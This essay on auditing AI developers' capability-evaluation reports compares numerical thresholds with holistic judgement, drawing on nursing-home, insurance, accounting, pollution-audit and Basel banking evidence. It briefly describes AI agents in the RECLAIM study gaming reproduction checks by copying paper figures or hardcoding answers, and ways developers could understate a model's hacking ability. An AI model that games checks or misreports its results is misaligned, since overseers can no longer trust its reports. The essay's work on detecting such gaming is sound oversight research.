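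The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI focuses the most on the quality of the tests. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations that are internally sound, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible by others. A weak set-up might be reproducible without meeting the first two requirements. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk under the code. Because the state of the art changes as methods improve, the code won't go out of date as quickly as a fixed token limit would, but developers can't be certain in advance that the AI Office will consider their methods current.

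### Auditing compliance and auditing the truth of a result

SB 53's two bans call for different kinds of audit. An auditor can check a statement about whether a developer followed its framework by comparing the developer's conduct with that document, but needs evidence about the model itself to check a statement about catastrophic risk. The Illinois audits compare conduct with a document, as do the audits of internal controls that six AI companies promised in their accord with President Trump.

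How much a compliance audit differs from an audit of the result depends on how the developer worded its framework. If the developer promised to "run the hacking test before release", an auditor can confirm this from a log in a few minutes without learning whether the score was any good. If it promised to "use the strongest elicitation methods available", the auditor has to judge the quality of the evaluation, including by asking about harnesses, token limits and failed runs, which makes the compliance audit close to an audit of the result.

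This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company with a narrow framework will find it easier to get a clean audit than one that commits to excellent testing and sometimes falls short. SB 53 also lets a large developer make a material change to its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the invented developer raised its action level from 50% to 60% after seeing a score of 54%, and explained why, it could remain fully compliant, and its compliance record over several years would show no failure.

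One provision of SB 53 could, however, give an auditor something firmer to check than the developer's own wording. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If standards bodies publish serious requirements for evaluations and a developer claims to follow them, the auditor can check its evaluations against those requirements. But the developer could also openly decline to adopt them, since the law requires only a description of its approach.

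Readers who see a clean compliance audit next to a score may assume that the auditor confirmed the 41%, when the auditor confirmed only that staff ran the test and published the result. The reasoning in *Omnicare* applies to auditors as much as to developers, because readers infer from an opinion what work was done to support it. An auditor could prevent the confusion by stating, for each important result, whether it recounted the solved tasks, reran the test, examined the claim about the model's ability, or only checked that the developer followed its procedure.

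A favourable audit would not necessarily protect the developer from a regulator either. In its 1984 statement, the FTC wrote that approval from an industry's self-regulatory group would not automatically protect a company, and that the agency would judge each case independently. If the FTC took the same view of AI auditors, it could still bring a case like the one it brought against Workado against a developer with a clean audit and a misleading advertisement.

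## Whether fixed rules or judgement give steadier and more honest verdicts

The usual argument for numerical limits is that two auditors who apply the same limit will reach the same verdict, while the usual argument for judgement is that a developer can't design its report to barely meet a limit if there isn't one. Nobody appears to have tested either claim on auditors of AI developers, but researchers have studied inspectors, underwriters, accountants and pollution auditors, and have measured how consistently AI models grade.

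### Many rules against a few broad standards

The best evidence that precise rules can produce inconsistent verdicts comes from nursing home inspections. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards, which required, for example, a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors had to check more than a thousand, including state rules. The researchers expected the Australian standards to be less reliable.

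To find out, they sent one of two experienced nurses into each of about 50 Australian homes at the same time as the government's inspection team. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". For the homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes before comparing notes and in 94% afterwards. Their total scores correlated at 0.93 before any discussion.

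American studies found much less agreement. In one, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart. They cited 437 violations, of which only 8% were on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, a second team cited only 25% of the rules that the official team had cited, although it found twice as many violations. In a study in New York and Massachusetts, both teams were in the home together, and 58% of violations were on both lists.

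These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Australian figure includes cases where both sides agreed that a home had met the standard, while the American figures count only violations. If the state and federal teams had 500 standards to check in each home, they disagreed on about 20 and agreed on 480, or 96%, which is a higher rate than the Australians'.

But most of that agreement means very little, because nearly every rating was "met". Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

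κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 500 standards, kappa for the state and federal teams is only about 0.13. The average home in the Australian sample met 18 of the 31 standards, or 58%. For a standard that 58% of homes met, 88% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.75. So Australia still looks much more consistent. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their own conclusion may be wrong.

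They explain the difference by what they saw on more than 100 inspections. American inspectors couldn't keep so many rules in mind, so they tended to decide that something was wrong and then search the list for a rule to cite. As a result, the same problem could lead to three citations, one or none. The inspectors then ticked "met" for the remaining rules without discussing them. Australian teams listed the good and bad points under each standard and had to give the home's managers reasons for every rating.

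Inspectors can also agree because they all miss the same things. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspections failed to uncover such rates. Similarly, an AI auditor who reads the logs of failed runs will sometimes disagree with colleagues who compare only the totals, and will usually be right.

I read this study as evidence against having too many rules rather than against numerical limits. Auditors could easily apply a single tolerance to a single test consistently. But if a standard set separate limits for the score gap, token budget, number of runs, harness and share of refusals, 30 evaluations would require 150 checks. An auditor with a few days would probably skip some.

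People who apply broad standards need to agree on what they mean. In Australia, 93% of nursing directors had taken a course on the standards, but the researchers still thought inspectors in different states applied them differently. A small number of AI audit firms could likewise develop different ideas of "reasonable" unless they regularly discussed cases together.

### Choosing which number to use

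A numerical test gives consistent verdicts only once somebody has chosen the test. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published psychology studies and used several criteria to decide how many had replicated. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) gives the results:

| Criterion for a successful replication | Share of studies |
|---|---|
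| The new result was statistically significant | 36% |
| The team that repeated the study judged that it had replicated | 39% |
| The original effect size was inside the new 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The original and new results combined were significant | 68% |

Anyone who recalculates one of the three numerical criteria from the same data should get the same result, but the results range from 36% to 68% depending on the criterion. The subjective figure falls within that range, though it isn't independent evidence because the teams knew their own statistical results when they made their judgements.

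The 68% figure depends on assuming that the original results were unbiased, which is doubtful because the average effect in the new studies was only about half as large. An AI auditor who averaged the developer's 41% with the rerun's 48% and reported 44.5% would be making the same assumption about the developer's result.

AI auditors should have less trouble than the psychologists did, because they can rerun the same tasks on the same model, while the psychologists had to find new participants. Even so, four of the six numerical tests applied earlier to the invented developer's report rejected it, and two accepted it. If auditors can choose the test after seeing the scores, a numerical standard leaves them about as much freedom as a holistic one.

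### How far experts differ when each judges alone

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman measured how much underwriters at an insurance company disagree. The company constructed realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters each priced them, as he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). He then took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, he says that the company's figure was 55%, while people generally expect around 10%. The 55% was the median for underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and the median for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%.

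Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 are a typical disagreement, although Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* uses them to illustrate the more extreme ones. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average. If two AI auditors differed by the same proportion about what a model could do with better tools, one might estimate a score of 34% and the other 60%, on opposite sides of the 50% action level.

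The Australian inspectors probably agreed more in part because they had only three ratings to choose from. Underwriters who quoted $9,500 and $16,700 would have agreed if the company had asked only whether to offer insurance. AI auditors who only have to say whether a report was reasonable have even fewer options than the inspectors, so they may often agree on the verdict while disagreeing about how capable the model is. That disagreement would matter most for models close to the action level.

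Differences between experts are not always mistakes. John Kay's *Book review* (2021) discusses the book in which Kahneman and two co-authors set out these ideas. Kay points out that nobody knows the correct insurance premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has ended, and that customers shop around. A customer who takes the lowest quote is likely to pick an underwriter who has underestimated the risk, so the errors don't cancel out.

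Developers that choose their own auditors can shop around for a favourable verdict. Suppose 60% of auditors would reject a certain report. If the developer could consult five of them before choosing, and they judged independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would accept it. Inconsistency between auditors would then bias verdicts in the developer's favour.

Audit firms could measure their own inconsistency by giving the same file, including the logs, the rerun and the developer's explanations, to several auditors who don't confer, and publishing how often the verdicts differ. This would cost far less than repeating the audit, since one team would already have collected the evidence. With only three firms, ten old files would provide 30 pairs of verdicts to compare. That small sample should be enough to reveal disagreement on the scale that Kahneman found.

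### AI models as reviewers

AI models often grade tasks that have no single correct answer. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much freedom to give them, using 378 actions from nine games of a simulated crisis. In each game, a player proposed an action and stated its chance of success. A grader then set the difficulty, and a 20-sided die roll decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same throughout, so an outcome could change only if the grader ruled differently.

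One version used a formula with no AI involved. In another, an AI could adjust the formula's result within limits if it gave reasons. In a third, the AI set the difficulty freely. Epstein then had the same AI grade the same actions again and counted how many outcomes changed:

| Freedom given to the grader | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a formula | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Judges freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

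The formula alone always gives the same answer, so its inconsistency would be zero. Starting from a formula removed most of the inconsistency in Opus's rulings and more than half in Gemini's. Opus was the more consistent of the two even though it kept the difficulty the formula gave in only 16.4% of rulings, compared with 92.9% for Gemini, so leaving the formula's result unchanged doesn't fully explain the improvement.

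If an AI grading a 200-task test without fixed rules changed 15.9% of its marks on a second reading, that would be about 32 marks. If each change was equally likely to go up or down, the grader would add about 2.8 percentage points of random variation to the score. If only 2.9% of its marks changed, it would add about 1.2 points. An auditor who leaves this variation out of the standard error will therefore raise too many false alarms.

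Overall scores can conceal most of these changes, which is another reason to require task-by-task results. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, but 24 became successes and 16 became failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight.

Epstein also broke down the variation in the actions' chances of success. The action itself accounted for 34.0%, the choice of AI for 1.0%, the amount of freedom for 0.2%, and the interaction between AI and freedom for 5.6%. The other 59.2% was unexplained. So the two AIs were similarly harsh overall but differed mainly on individual cases. An auditor could correct for a grader that was always five points too harsh, but not for one whose errors vary unpredictably from case to case.

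The experiment measured whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were right, and covered only two AIs judging alone. Epstein has not yet tested whether the results hold for ordinary grading of AI work.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with people. Two human experts independently labelled 200 failed runs by AI agents, using 12 categories of failure, and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference labels with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement was below 0.5 for half of the categories, so reviewers still disagreed considerably even with a detailed list of faults.

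The team also looked for tasks that were well designed and hard. An AI reviewer reduced 1,311 candidates to 307. Fourteen people then applied the same criteria to those 307 and kept a little over a third. The AI was a useful first filter but far too lenient to make the final decision. People reviewed only the tasks it had passed, so the number of good tasks it rejected is unknown.

Human experts are scarce, so auditors will be tempted to rely on AI reviewers, which can read every log and easily repeat their reviews, making their consistency easy to measure. But two AI reviewers may agree because they share blind spots, so human experts still need to check a sample of their decisions, including decisions to accept a report.

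### Gaming precise rules and vague ones

A rule can be perfectly consistent and still be easy to game. Epstein's formula started from the player's own stated chance of success. A player who claimed 80% instead of 60% would have lowered the difficulty from 9 to 5. The players in the experiment followed a script and never tried this, but a company with money at stake probably would.

Nursing home managers in the United States showed Braithwaite and Braithwaite how they kept records to match whatever inspectors would look for. One said, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." The researchers warn that if inspectors count how many residents attend activities, managers will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Volkswagen gamed emissions testing in a more elaborate way, with software that recognised the official test.

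Inspectors also got around precise rules. Until 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents. Some secretly added a resident who seemed badly treated, and others saved time by adding someone they had already talked to over lunch. If a standard requires AI auditors to rerun six randomly chosen evaluations, it should also let them openly add one that looks suspicious.

The best evidence that vague standards have the same problem comes from accounting. *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) surveyed 253 auditors from one of the five largest firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, meaning to make its profits look higher or lower than they should.

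When an accounting standard was precise, managers were more likely to structure a transaction around it. For example, if a rule treated a lease as a purchase once the payments reached 90% of the asset's value, a company that wanted to keep the debt off its accounts could write a lease for 89%. When the standard was imprecise, managers were more likely to seek the accounting result they wanted without structuring a transaction, presumably by arguing for a convenient interpretation.

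Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were less likely to demand a correction when a company had structured a transaction to comply with a precise rule, or when the rule was vague. In the first situation, the auditor can't point to a violation, and in the second, the auditor may be unable to prove that the client's interpretation is wrong. Overall, auditors required corrections in 44% of cases.

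An AI developer could structure a test in a similar way. Suppose the model in the invented case really solves 96 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 48%. If the developer adds 40 tasks that no current model can solve, the score falls to 40%. An auditor who reruns all 240 tasks will also get about 40%, so the report will pass any tolerance. A holistic reviewer could ask why the developer added the tasks, but the developer might have a plausible answer, such as wanting the test to be able to measure better models.

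The survey relies on auditors' memories and covers only one firm and only the attempts that auditors noticed. An attempt to exploit a vague standard may be harder to recognise than a lease written for 89%, so the survey probably undercounts those attempts. It therefore can't establish which kind of standard managers abuse more, but it undermines the claim that judgement is hard to game.

Auditors were also more likely to demand corrections from small clients. The survey doesn't prove that they were afraid of losing large ones, but the finding is worrying for AI, where the most important clients will all be very large companies.

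### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Most of these were textile factories, where the measurements cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, but a factory typically paid its auditor only about 24,000. This suggests that some auditors made up their readings.

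In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

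The clearest evidence of false reporting came from particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings that were just under the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Independent readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
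| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Auditors paid by the factories reported that 93% of the factories complied with this limit, but the independent engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms joining. Actual pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest factories. Factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them the previous year.

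The legal limit was a precise number under both systems, but auditors misreported readings on a large scale under the old one, when the factories paid them. A numerical standard is therefore little protection against an auditor who wants to please the client. The experiment didn't test a holistic standard, but I expect one would have done no better under the old system, since an auditor willing to invent a reading could also invent a favourable opinion.

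The numerical limit did make the cheating easier to detect, because so many readings were just below it. An AI regulator using a fixed threshold could look for the same pattern, whereas holistic verdicts leave no comparable one. Suppose a developer publishes 30 results on tests like the invented one, and auditors apply a five-point tolerance. If the developer is honest, only about two of the 30 gaps should favour it by between 3.75 and 5 points. Ten such gaps would be a strong reason to investigate.

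Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for example, a factory could still secretly pay the auditor for a good report.

#### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

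Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A frontier developer might have only three or four qualified auditors to choose from, some with other business ties to the company. But a random choice among three would still prevent the developer from picking the most lenient one, and developers could pay into a common fund fairly easily.

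Independent payment may matter even more when an auditor has few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year, so losing one was usually a modest setback. An AI auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. A body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These proposals are weaker than the Gujarat reforms if developers still choose and pay their auditors, but they would be easier to introduce.

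Repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses suit scores better than overall judgements. A second team could rerun six of the 30 evaluations that an auditor had checked and compare the results, much as the engineers did with emissions. An opinion that a report was reasonable can't be checked this way. Auditors who were paid for agreeing with a second reviewer would have a reason to guess that reviewer's opinion. A regulator would do better to check the auditors' work, for example by asking whether they read the failed runs, requested the logs of abandoned runs and recorded the evidence against their own conclusion.

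## Combining numerical triggers with judgement

An auditor can combine fixed limits with overall judgement. For example, the auditor can use a numerical limit to choose which reports to examine closely, or can judge freely but always reject reports with certain faults. The table applies four such designs to the invented report, in which the developer reported 41% and the auditor got 48%.

| Design | Effect on the invented report | Main weakness |
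|---|---|---|
| A number starts an inquiry | A gap above five points sends the report to a reviewer, who decides | Nobody looks closely at reports with small gaps |
| A number creates a presumption | The auditor rejects the report unless the developer can explain the gap | A developer with many experts can nearly always offer some explanation |
| A floor of practices to follow or explain | The developer logs every run, discloses its token limit and so on, or publishes its reasons for not doing so | A developer can follow every practice and still draw a bad conclusion |
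| Judgement with automatic failures | A reviewer weighs all the evidence, but a hidden run means rejection | Somebody still has to decide whether the developer hid a run |

An inquiry and a presumption of fault lead to different verdicts when evidence is missing. Suppose the developer has lost its logs, so nobody can find out why the two scores differ. An auditor conducting an ordinary inquiry accepts the report because there is no proof of a fault, while one applying a presumption rejects it because the developer can't show there was none. In *Bratt v Jones*, the Court of Appeal refused to put this burden of proof on property valuers. The case for putting it on AI developers is stronger, because they hold nearly all the evidence and decide what to log.

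### The Basel test for banks' risk models

Banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses, if supervisors approve. Holding capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a model that understates its risk, much as an AI developer can gain from a test that understates a dangerous ability. Supervisors therefore compare the model's forecasts with the bank's results, under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*.

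For each trading day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and a sound model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, where supervisors generally take no action. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone (yellow in older descriptions), and ten or more put it in the red zone.

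The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each number of exceptions for models of different quality. Adding these up shows how often each model would land in each zone:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
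| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The committee starts the amber zone at five exceptions because that is the lowest number for which a sound model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. The false-alarm rate is higher than 5% because exactly five exceptions already count as amber.

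A model with 98% coverage has twice as many bad days as it should, but it still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The guidance describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as low, which is true of a model with 95% coverage but not of this one. The model's error is fairly small, though, since its loss forecast is about 12% too low if the bank's results follow a bell curve.

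Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would reject 92% of sound models. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would reject just 1.4% of sound models but accept 37.5% of models with only 97% coverage. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives this trade-off as its reason for not using a single threshold.

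#### How much freedom supervisors have

In the amber zone, the guidance tells supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information before they act. The presumption that the model is inaccurate should grow with each exception. But the main rule limits supervisors' freedom, because it says that they will impose a higher capital requirement in this zone and that the number of exceptions should generally inform its size. The multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 with five exceptions and 1.92 with nine. In the red zone, supervisors automatically raise it to 2.00, or they may ban the model.

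The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is about 13%, roughly what is needed to raise a model's coverage from 98% to 99% if results follow a bell curve. The bank can therefore keep using a doubtful model, but with a correction for its probable error. An AI standard could similarly require the invented developer, while an inquiry is open, to choose its safeguards as if its score were 53.8%, the upper limit of the auditor's result, which is above the action level of 50%.

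The rules also limit which explanations count. A bank has to document and explain every exception, but it can have one disregarded only if it shows that the loss came from a risk with too little market data to model, and that it already held separate capital for that risk exceeding the whole loss. In the committee's example, a trading desk forecasts a maximum loss of €1 million and loses €1.5 million. Separate capital of €0.8 million would cover the unexpected €0.5 million, but the exception still counts because the capital is less than the full €1.5 million loss.

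If the bank can't calculate a day's forecast or result, that day counts as an exception too. An AI auditor could likewise count missing runs against whichever conclusion the developer wants. If the developer claims a model can't hack, each missing run would count as a success for the model.

For individual trading desks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision leaves less to judgement but sets a much higher limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with a standard formula, which banks usually find less favourable. A sound model would almost never have that many, but a model with only 95% coverage would still pass this count about half the time. A second count, at a less extreme loss level, would catch some of those that pass. When a penalty is automatic, no one can excuse an unlucky result, so the limit has to be high enough that a sound model will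 hardly ever exceed it by chance.

Basel's test has a big advantage over rerunning an AI evaluation because it compares a bank's forecast with the money the bank actually made or lost, whereas a rerun compares a test with the same test. A green result is therefore some evidence that the bank's model works. A small gap between two AI scores is weaker evidence, because both sides may have used the same weak set-up.

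### Warning and action bands in laboratories

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water face a similar problem. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. Under the international standard ISO 13528, the organiser can calculate

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

where σ is the spread that the organiser allows for competent laboratories. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is acceptable. Beyond that it is a warning signal, and from 3 upwards, or −3 downwards, it is an action signal. If competent laboratories' results follow a bell curve with spread σ, about 4.3% of them will get a warning and 0.3% an action signal.

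A warning usually means that the laboratory should check its procedure. One warning is weak evidence of a fault, but a competent laboratory would get two in a row only about once in 540 pairs of rounds. Organisers can therefore reasonably treat a repeated warning more seriously. The same approach would work for a developer whose reports are slightly off in consecutive releases.

The paired test gave the invented report a z of 2.3, which would be a warning. But σ depends partly on how much variation AI auditors choose to tolerate. If they accepted a σ of five points between competent teams on hacking tests, the seven-point gap would have a z of only 1.4 and would not trigger a warning. The bands are less objective than they look unless somebody has measured how much competent teams' results differ.

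### What happens when two tests are combined

How strict a combination is depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. Suppose 10 of 100 reports are misleading. A numerical test flags half of the misleading reports and 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer flags 80% of the misleading reports and 20% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, the auditor can multiply the rates to find the share of each group that both would flag.

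Both will flag 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the misleading reports and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the sound ones. Both will pass 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the misleading reports and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the sound ones, so at least one will flag the remaining 90% of misleading reports and 28% of sound ones.

| Rule for rejecting a report | Misleading reports caught (of 10) | Sound reports rejected (of 90) | Share of rejections that are right |
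|---|---|---|---|
| The number flags it | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| The reviewer flags it | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Both flag it | 4 | about 2 | 69% |
| Either flags it | 9 | about 25 | 26% |

If a numerical threshold is used only to decide which reports get reviewed, a report is judged misleading only when it crosses the threshold and the reviewer also flags it. This catches fewer misleading reports than either test would alone, but it protects honest developers and saves work.

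The time saved depends on which test comes first. Suppose a numerical check takes 10 hours, a review takes 60, and a report fails only if both flag it. If auditors check all 100 reports and then review the 14 that the check flags, the work takes 1,840 hours. If they review all 100 first and then check the 26 that the reviewer flags, it takes 6,260 hours. The same reports fail in both cases. When either flag is enough for rejection, starting with the numerical check saves much less time, because reviewers still have to read the other 86 reports.

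The best rule also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Compared with requiring both flags, relying on the reviewer alone catches four more misleading reports but rejects about 16 more sound ones, so it is better if a miss does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. Rejecting on either flag catches one more misleading report for about seven more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about seven times as harmful. That is plausible when a report hides a dangerous hacking ability, but much less plausible when it exaggerates a coding test score by two points. At these rates, using the number alone is never the best of the four rules, however the two harms compare, though it may still be attractive because it doesn't need a reviewer.

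Basel uses both kinds of rule in another test, which compares the daily profits in a desk's risk model with those in the bank's pricing systems. The test measures the correlation between the two sets of figures and the largest difference between their distributions. A desk is green if it has both a correlation above 0.80 and a difference below 0.09. It is red if it has either a correlation below 0.70 or a difference above 0.12. Otherwise, it is amber. An AI standard could likewise make it hard for a report to pass without scrutiny or fail automatically, and send the rest to a reviewer.

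#### When the two tests share a mistake

The reviewer's errors and the numerical test's errors may not be independent. In the extreme case, the reviewer flags every report that the test flags, plus some others. Combining them then adds nothing, because requiring both flags gives the same results as the test alone, and accepting either gives the same results as the reviewer alone. This could happen if the reviewer sees that a report failed the test and looks for a reason to agree. To prevent this, reviewers could write a first opinion from the logs and the developer's report before they learn the size of the gap.

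Auditors also need a way to find misleading reports that the numerical trigger doesn't flag. In the example, 5 of the 86 unflagged reports are misleading. If reviewers read ten of the 86 at random, they have a 47% chance of reading at least one misleading report, and the sample also helps them estimate how many go unflagged.

### Judgement with automatic failures

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined judgement with automatic failures to test whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. Before the agents started, the researchers fixed which result each agent had to reproduce and how close it had to come. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, then read the files and transcript from each run and scored the run from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a successful reproduction.

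The auditor had to treat the agent's report as unverified claims and trace every number to the computation that produced it. If the evidence was unclear, the auditor could recalculate results from saved outputs, but it never repeated the whole experiment. When it found a violation, it recorded the type and severity. High-severity violations included copying the number from the paper, writing the answer into the program as a constant, and reporting a substitute measure in place of the required one. Any high-severity violation set the score to zero, however good the rest of the work was.

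The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts. Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82, a measure that falls when the auditor accepts runs that the graders reject or rejects runs that they accept. If the graders also confirmed 73 runs, they and the auditor both confirmed about 60 of the same runs. Since only one person graded each run, the study can't show whether two people would have agreed with each other more often.

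The automatic zero makes the consequence of a violation consistent, but the AI auditor still has to judge whether a violation happened and how severe it was. If an auditor wrongly finds a serious violation in 1% of honest evaluations, and one such violation fails the whole report, then 26% of honest reports with 30 evaluations will fail. Salunkhe and colleagues mention a reproduction challenge at a 2026 machine-learning conference whose organisers re-verified every claim that a paper's result was false. An AI audit should have a similar check before an automatic failure takes effect.

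RECLAIM graded AI agents, which have no reputation to lose, so its list of violations needs some changes before it is applied to companies. Automatic failure makes most sense for faults that a competent developer is unlikely to commit by accident and that an auditor can prove from records, such as editing a log or publishing one model's score under another model's name. A low token limit is a poor reason for automatic failure because whether it matters depends on the test.

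#### A gate that withholds a verdict

A fixed list of checks can also determine whether the evidence is good enough to judge at all. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) designed such a list for audits of safety benchmarks in *Auditing the Audit*. These audits reword the test questions to see whether the model's score changes only when it should. The study covered all ten combinations of two small open models and five benchmarks.

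To count as confirmed evidence, a combination had to pass six checks:

- the rewording reached the program that grades the answers;
- the model scored above a baseline;
- the score changes used for comparison were not too small to divide by sensibly;
- the calculation of uncertainty kept each question paired with its reworded version;
- the auditor disclosed whether rewording was supposed to change the answer;
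- the auditor checked that repairs to the software had not caused new faults.

None of the ten combinations passed, and none could have, because the last two checks existed only as proposals. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three used a grading program that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two reached only an "exploratory" status. The result is not evidence of how many benchmark audits are sound.

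The faults Li and colleagues found in their own work are better evidence that the checks are needed. On two benchmarks, one kind of rewording never reached the grading program, so the model was answering the original questions. A check elsewhere in the software had suggested that this happened to no more than 1.8% of questions. Anyone who read only the final figures could have concluded that the model's answers were impressively stable.

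The researchers also introduced a new fault while fixing an old one. An auditor whose rerun gives a different score from the developer's should therefore check their own software before accusing anyone.

The gate's own numerical limits need the same scrutiny. One limit is 0.02, but two standard errors on a 200-question test are about 0.07, so chance could easily push a result across that limit. Long lists of checks also reject good work. A sound audit with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent checks will pass all six only 74% of the time.

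Failing this gate means the evidence is not good enough, which is milder than calling the benchmark bad. AI auditors could use the same third verdict, "not established", when a claim may be true but the developer's test can't support it.

### A floor of practices to follow or explain

A floor of this kind needs some agreement about which practices belong in it. Experts have begun to produce lists, including a first set of consensus guidance from Evals-Consensus. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026), the group consulted the public and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The guidance covers constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and reporting their results. Reuel and colleagues also used a systematic review of evaluation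 practices as input to a Delphi study on consensus standards.

Governments have also published a list, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, written for outside evaluators, recommends, for example, that they compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network's related post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, describes the general aim as sharing enough for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

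Some of this advice shows why developers should be allowed to depart from a rule if they explain why. The network recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way when they compare models. Like OpenAI's guidance, though, it says that how closely the set-ups should match depends on the purpose of the test. A strict rule requiring identical prompts would penalise a developer for using different prompts to elicit a dangerous ability properly, while a follow-or-explain rule would let the developer give its reason.

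Agreement among experts is only modest evidence that a practice works. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asked people with relevant experience to rate their agreement with proposed audit requirements on a five-point scale. There is no complete list of such people, so the researchers chose whom to invite instead of sampling at random. Ratings like these can show that practitioners find a requirement sensible, but not that auditors who apply it catch more misleading reports.

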